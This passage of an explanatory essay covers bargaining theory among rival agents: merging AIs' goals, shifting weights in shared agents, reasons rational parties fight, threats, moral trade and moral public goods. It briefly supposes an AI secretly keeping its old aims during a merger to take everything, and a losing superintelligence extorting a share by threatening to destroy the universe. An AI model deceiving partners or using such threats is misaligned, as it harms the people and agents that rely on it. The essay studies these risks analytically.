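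But weights that match the AIs' odds of winning can leave one of them with nothing, so they have to negotiate over results. Suppose the paperclip AI had a 70% chance of winning and the merged AI used 70-30 weights. A tonne of blue ore would then be worth 0.7 points as paperclips and only 0.6 as thumbtacks, so the merged AI would make only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would refuse to merge, because it could expect 90 thumbtacks from a war. The two could instead agree to use 30 tonnes of the blue ore for paperclips and the rest for thumbtacks, which would give them 230 paperclips and 140 thumbtacks, compared with an expected 210 and 90 from a war.

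The handover is also risky because, if one AI shuts down first, the other can keep its old aims and take everything. Both need to check that the new AI has the agreed aims and that no copy of either old AI remains.

### When the parties make different predictions

Delegated agents can't merge their principals' aims on their own authority, but two principals could decide to share one agent. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies how such an agent should treat them, with examples ranging from a couple with a household robot to two countries with a very powerful AI. If the terms of sharing are unattractive, each party may build its own system instead, which between countries could mean an arms race.

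When both parties have the same beliefs about the world, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a simple answer. The agent should add up the parties' satisfaction, using weights that never change. Critch proved that this can fail when their beliefs differ. The agent then has to judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It also has to shift weight towards whichever party's beliefs better predict what the agent observes:

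new weight is proportional to old weight × the probability the party gave to what happened

Suppose both parties start with a weight of 0.5, and each weight is multiplied by the probability that party gave to the actual outcome. One party thinks an event has a probability of 0.8, and the other 0.4. If it happens, the products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first party counts twice as much as the second. If it doesn't, the products are 0.1 and 0.3, so the second party counts three times as much as the first.

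The parties accept these shifts in weight because they work like a bet that each expects to win. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. With equal, fixed weights, the robot would always split the cake, and each would get 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

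They can't both be right to expect this. The bet produces 30 in total whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice gains from betting only if red is more than two-thirds likely, and Bob only if it is less than one-third likely. If the colours are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average instead of 20. The shifting weights are best according to the parties' own beliefs, but an outsider might reasonably advise them to split the cake.

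The shifts can also become extreme. If ten events happen and one party had given each of them twice the probability the other did, it ends up with 1,024 times the other's weight. Good predictions can concentrate control, just as patience concentrates wealth. The parties could cap the shifts, but each would then expect less from the deal.

Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and that they still disagree. But negotiating rivals often have reasons to hide their beliefs.

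### Why rational parties still fight

Tomasik points out that two evenly matched bull seals could divide a harem instead of injuring each other. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that charities on opposite sides of issues such as gun control take the part of their spending that would cancel out and give it to a cause both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that does this. Compromise must be harder than these examples suggest, or we would see more of it. Each side may think its own dollars are more effective, and some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

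One reason Fearon gives for why rational states might fail to agree is that each has *private information* and an incentive to misrepresent it. In his $100 example, if both states were certain of winning, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy both. Rational states with the same information should agree on the odds, so a disagreement like this means at least one knows something the other doesn't.

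A disagreement doesn't have to be that extreme to cause a war. Suppose A and B dispute $100, and war would cost each of them $20. B has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A knows only that there is a 60% chance B is weak. So a strong B won't accept less than $50, while a weak B will accept $10.

If A offers $50, it avoids war and keeps $50. If it offers $10, a weak B accepts and A keeps $90, but a strong B fights, and war is worth $10 to A. The low offer is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = $58 on average, so A makes it despite the 40% chance of war. B can't prevent the war just by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same to get another $40.

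Another reason is a *commitment problem*, in which both parties would prefer some deal to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how this can lead to war when power shifts quickly, even if both sides have complete information. Suppose two states share a territory's yearly income, and a war would permanently reduce that income by 20%. One state is declining and would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only 30% from next year on.

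A war this year would give the declining state 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the original income on average. If it waits, the rising state can demand 56% from next year, leaving the declining state with 44%. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's income, the declining state does better to attack now if its discount factor is above about 0.79. Both states would prefer a permanent 60-40 split in the declining state's favour to a war this year, which would give the rising state only 24%. But the rising state can't credibly promise to accept 40% once it is strong enough to demand 56%.

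Fearon's third reason is that some prizes are *indivisible*, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds this less convincing, since rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. They can also take turns or draw lots, as he notes Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war for the throne, both sides would do better with a lottery that gives A the same chance, but they need a way to make the loser accept the result.

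Powell also doubts that private information can explain long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually knew each other's strength well. Better information can also make a country more willing to fight, by revealing that its rival is impossible to satisfy, as happened when Britain learned more about what Hitler wanted in the late 1930s.

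He adds that peace can be expensive too, because each side may have to maintain an army to deter the other. If that costs more in the long run than a war to remove the threat, a state may prefer the war. This is an argument for merging rather than dividing, since rivals that merge no longer need to deter each other.

### Which obstacles could advanced agents remove?

Indivisible prizes should be the easiest obstacle to overcome if the agents can make binding agreements. They can run a lottery that both can check, and a program can transfer the prize to the winner.

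Lotteries also help with agents that prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share. Tomasik describes an agent that wants to build a single enormous happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. With half of 100 units of matter, it would get a value of 50² = 2,500, whereas a 50% chance of all 100 is worth 0.5 × 100² = 5,000. It would refuse an even split, but it should prefer a coin toss to a war with the same odds, because a coin toss destroys nothing.

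Private information is harder to deal with. Agents could read each other's code, but even genuine code may not reveal a hidden weapon, and revealing a secret advantage can destroy it. They could instead let a neutral program examine their secrets and report only who would probably win a fight. This protects secret advantages only if both sides trust the program and can check that the other has told it everything.

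Advanced agents might help most with commitment. Letting others read an agent's code can make some of its promises believable, and after a merger, no separate party is left to break the deal. But principals can undo a promise by replacing the agent that made it. Agents also have to become able to make such commitments before power shifts too far, and advanced AI could cause the rapid shift that Powell describes before it can make agreements binding. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's explanations for war to countries racing to build superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

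Distance is another difficulty. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, is about 110 million light-years across. Tomasik calculates that if representatives met at its centre, the most distant ones would need 55 million years to get there, and their decisions would take another 55 million to get back. It would also be hard to check whether agents in a distant galaxy had kept their promises, or to punish them if they hadn't.

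Like Sandberg, he therefore favours agreeing before anyone leaves. Each group could receive its own region of space, or every ship could carry the same compromise among everyone's aims, so that no group would gain by settling more than its share. But this works only if the settlers' values stay the same for billions of years, which Tomasik considers very hard to ensure.

### Threats

An agent that can bind itself to a peace agreement can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice demands 40 units of Bob's resources and commits herself to mistreating animals if he refuses. Carrying out the threat would use up 5 units of her own resources and be as bad for Bob as losing 60 units. If he believes her, he does better to give in, but he is still 40 units worse off than if she had never existed.

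Alice would lose by carrying out the threat, so it works only if Bob believes she would do it anyway. Bob can protect himself by committing never to pay, provided Alice learns this before she commits. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, Alice loses 5, Bob loses 60, and the animals suffer. The safe Pareto improvements described earlier might reduce such losses.

Even in ordinary bargaining, an agent can get a better deal by being able to do more harm. In Fearon's example, each state would refuse less than $30. If one state could raise the other's cost of war from $20 to $40, the other would accept anything above $10. Alexander mentions that a losing superintelligence might be able to ruin everything for the winner, perhaps even by destroying the universe. An agent with little chance of winning could demand a large share by threatening to do this.

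*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill for Forethought, treats threats as a major danger for the long-term future. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, and each unit does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. The harm then slightly outweighs all the good that the other 99% produces. The victims may also be the people with the best values, if they are unwilling to make threats themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents threats, because some would expect to gain by making them.

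### Trade between moral views

The essay's main question is whether the future could be nearly as good as possible even if most people never agree on what is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people's moral views will probably still differ, even with superintelligent advisers. They are more hopeful about *moral trade*, in which people exchange things because of their values. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob could agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both would think the world had improved.

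Such trades could be very large if different groups value different parts of the universe. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society, and a few want as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority all the other galaxies we can reach. Both would get nearly everything they want, even if the minority started with very little.

Groups can also build something together that suits both. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another only about wisdom, and each owns a galaxy. If they fill both galaxies with beings who are very happy and very wise, and this is 90% as good as the ideal by either standard, each group gets the equivalent of 1.8 ideal galaxies instead of one. But if the combination is less than 50% as good as the ideal, both do better on their own.

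Forethought expects trade to help least when each group wants something very specific and wants an unlimited amount of it. Groups that seem similar may have less to offer each other than groups that seem far apart. For example, if two religions each want the universe filled with worship of their own god, no temple would satisfy both. Someone who mainly wants to protect nature could trade with either.

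Moorhouse and MacAskill identify further obstacles. If only a few people hold power, the best moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Timing also matters, because people who are poor today might trade away distant galaxies for a comfortable life, but once rich they may want the galaxies too.

The essay made MacAskill somewhat more optimistic. He had earlier written that if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now estimates 5% to 10%.

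One objection to trade is that it serves only those who have something to offer. Farm animals and people who don't exist yet can't buy better treatment, so they depend on someone with resources who cares about them. A second objection is that paying for good behaviour encourages people to behave badly first. If Annie pays people to stop littering, Bob may start littering to collect the money, and it becomes hard to tell a trade from a threat. To tell them apart, the parties would need to agree on a starting point, such as how Bob behaved before he heard of Annie's offer.

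Some people also refuse to trade what they hold sacred. Tomasik notes that offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, although they may give up one sacred demand in return for another.

### Goods that everyone values a little

When only two groups trade, even a perfect hybrid good can at most double what each gets. Forethought's February 2026 article *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a way for large groups to gain far more.

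Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can use it to run simulations of themselves or to create a shared good that everyone values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and cares nothing about other people's simulations. The table shows the value one owner gets, counting a galaxy of the shared good as 1.

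| | All others run simulations | All others fund the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner runs simulations** | 1,000 | 1,000,999 |
| **Owner funds the shared good** | 1 | 1,000,000 |

A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, even if they never use it themselves. If everyone funds the shared good, each owner gets 1,000 times as much value as when everyone runs simulations. But whatever the others do, an owner gains 999 by running simulations instead, so without an agreement everyone does that. Milton Friedman described the same problem in 1962, when he wrote that people might willingly help the poor if they knew everyone else would too.

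Joint funding is worthwhile in this example only if more than 1,000 owners take part. Forethought therefore wants power to be widely shared, but under a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. A single dictator who owned all million galaxies would fill them with simulations, and so would a million owners with no way to bind one another.

An *assurance contract* is a voluntary alternative to taxes. People pay only if enough others sign, and no one is forced to pay for things they don't want. But a contract that requires every signature is fragile. If each of a million owners independently has a 99.999% chance of signing, the chance that they all sign is only about 1 in 22,000.

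Requiring 90% of the signatures creates a different problem. Suppose an owner thinks the share of others who will sign is equally likely to be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The chance that their own signature decides whether the contract succeeds is about 1 in 100,000. A deciding signature would bring them about 899,000, so the expected gain is about 9. But there is a 50% chance that the contract will succeed without them, in which case signing would leave them 999 worse off, an expected loss of about 500. Any owner with these beliefs should therefore refuse to sign.

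An appendix to *Moral public goods are a big deal* reports that, in models, such contracts usually fail for groups of thousands to tens of millions of people unless the gains are extremely large. Paying signers a small bonus if the contract fails doesn't help much, because people can still hope that others will contribute. The appendix also describes how someone who expects such a contract could avoid contributing by changing their own values so that they no longer care about the good. The organiser would leave them out, and they would keep their galaxy while others funded what they used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would fund the good.

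Forethought also considers cooperation between agents that have no contact. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents that make decisions in similar ways. An agent could treat its own choice to fund the shared good as evidence that the others will make the same choice. It would then have no reason to leave the funding to others, because refusing would be evidence that they will refuse too. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how similar the distant agents are.

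The case for joint funding depends on people always wanting more of both kinds of good. If people always give a fixed share of their wealth to shared goods, making those goods cheaper won't lead them to give more. Forethought acknowledges that people today behave roughly like this, since they rarely give much more after learning how much good a charity can do.

Wide ownership can also reduce funding for shared goods if each person wants only a limited amount for themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each owner keeps one unit before funding a shared good. A single owner would spend 999 units on the shared good, while a hundred owners would spend at most 900.

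A commenter on *Moral public goods*, an earlier post on the idea, questions whether people really want extreme poverty to end. If they did, the commenter argues, they would try harder to coordinate, so perhaps they give mainly to be seen as good, even if only by themselves. But people may also fail to coordinate because of the free-rider problem: they want poverty to end but hope that others will pay. Votes on taxes are a better test of what people want, because a voter who supports a tax agrees to pay on the condition that others pay too.

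People who coordinate successfully may still fund the wrong things. Suppose someone values a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone. Working with a billion fellow citizens then gives them 10 times as much value as working with all 10 billion people, so they will prefer national projects. A group may also agree on something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And people who share a value are easier to threaten, because one act can hurt them all.

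Distance would also make a tax on galaxies hard to enforce, since someone would have to check whether each galaxy contained the shared good or many copies of its owner.
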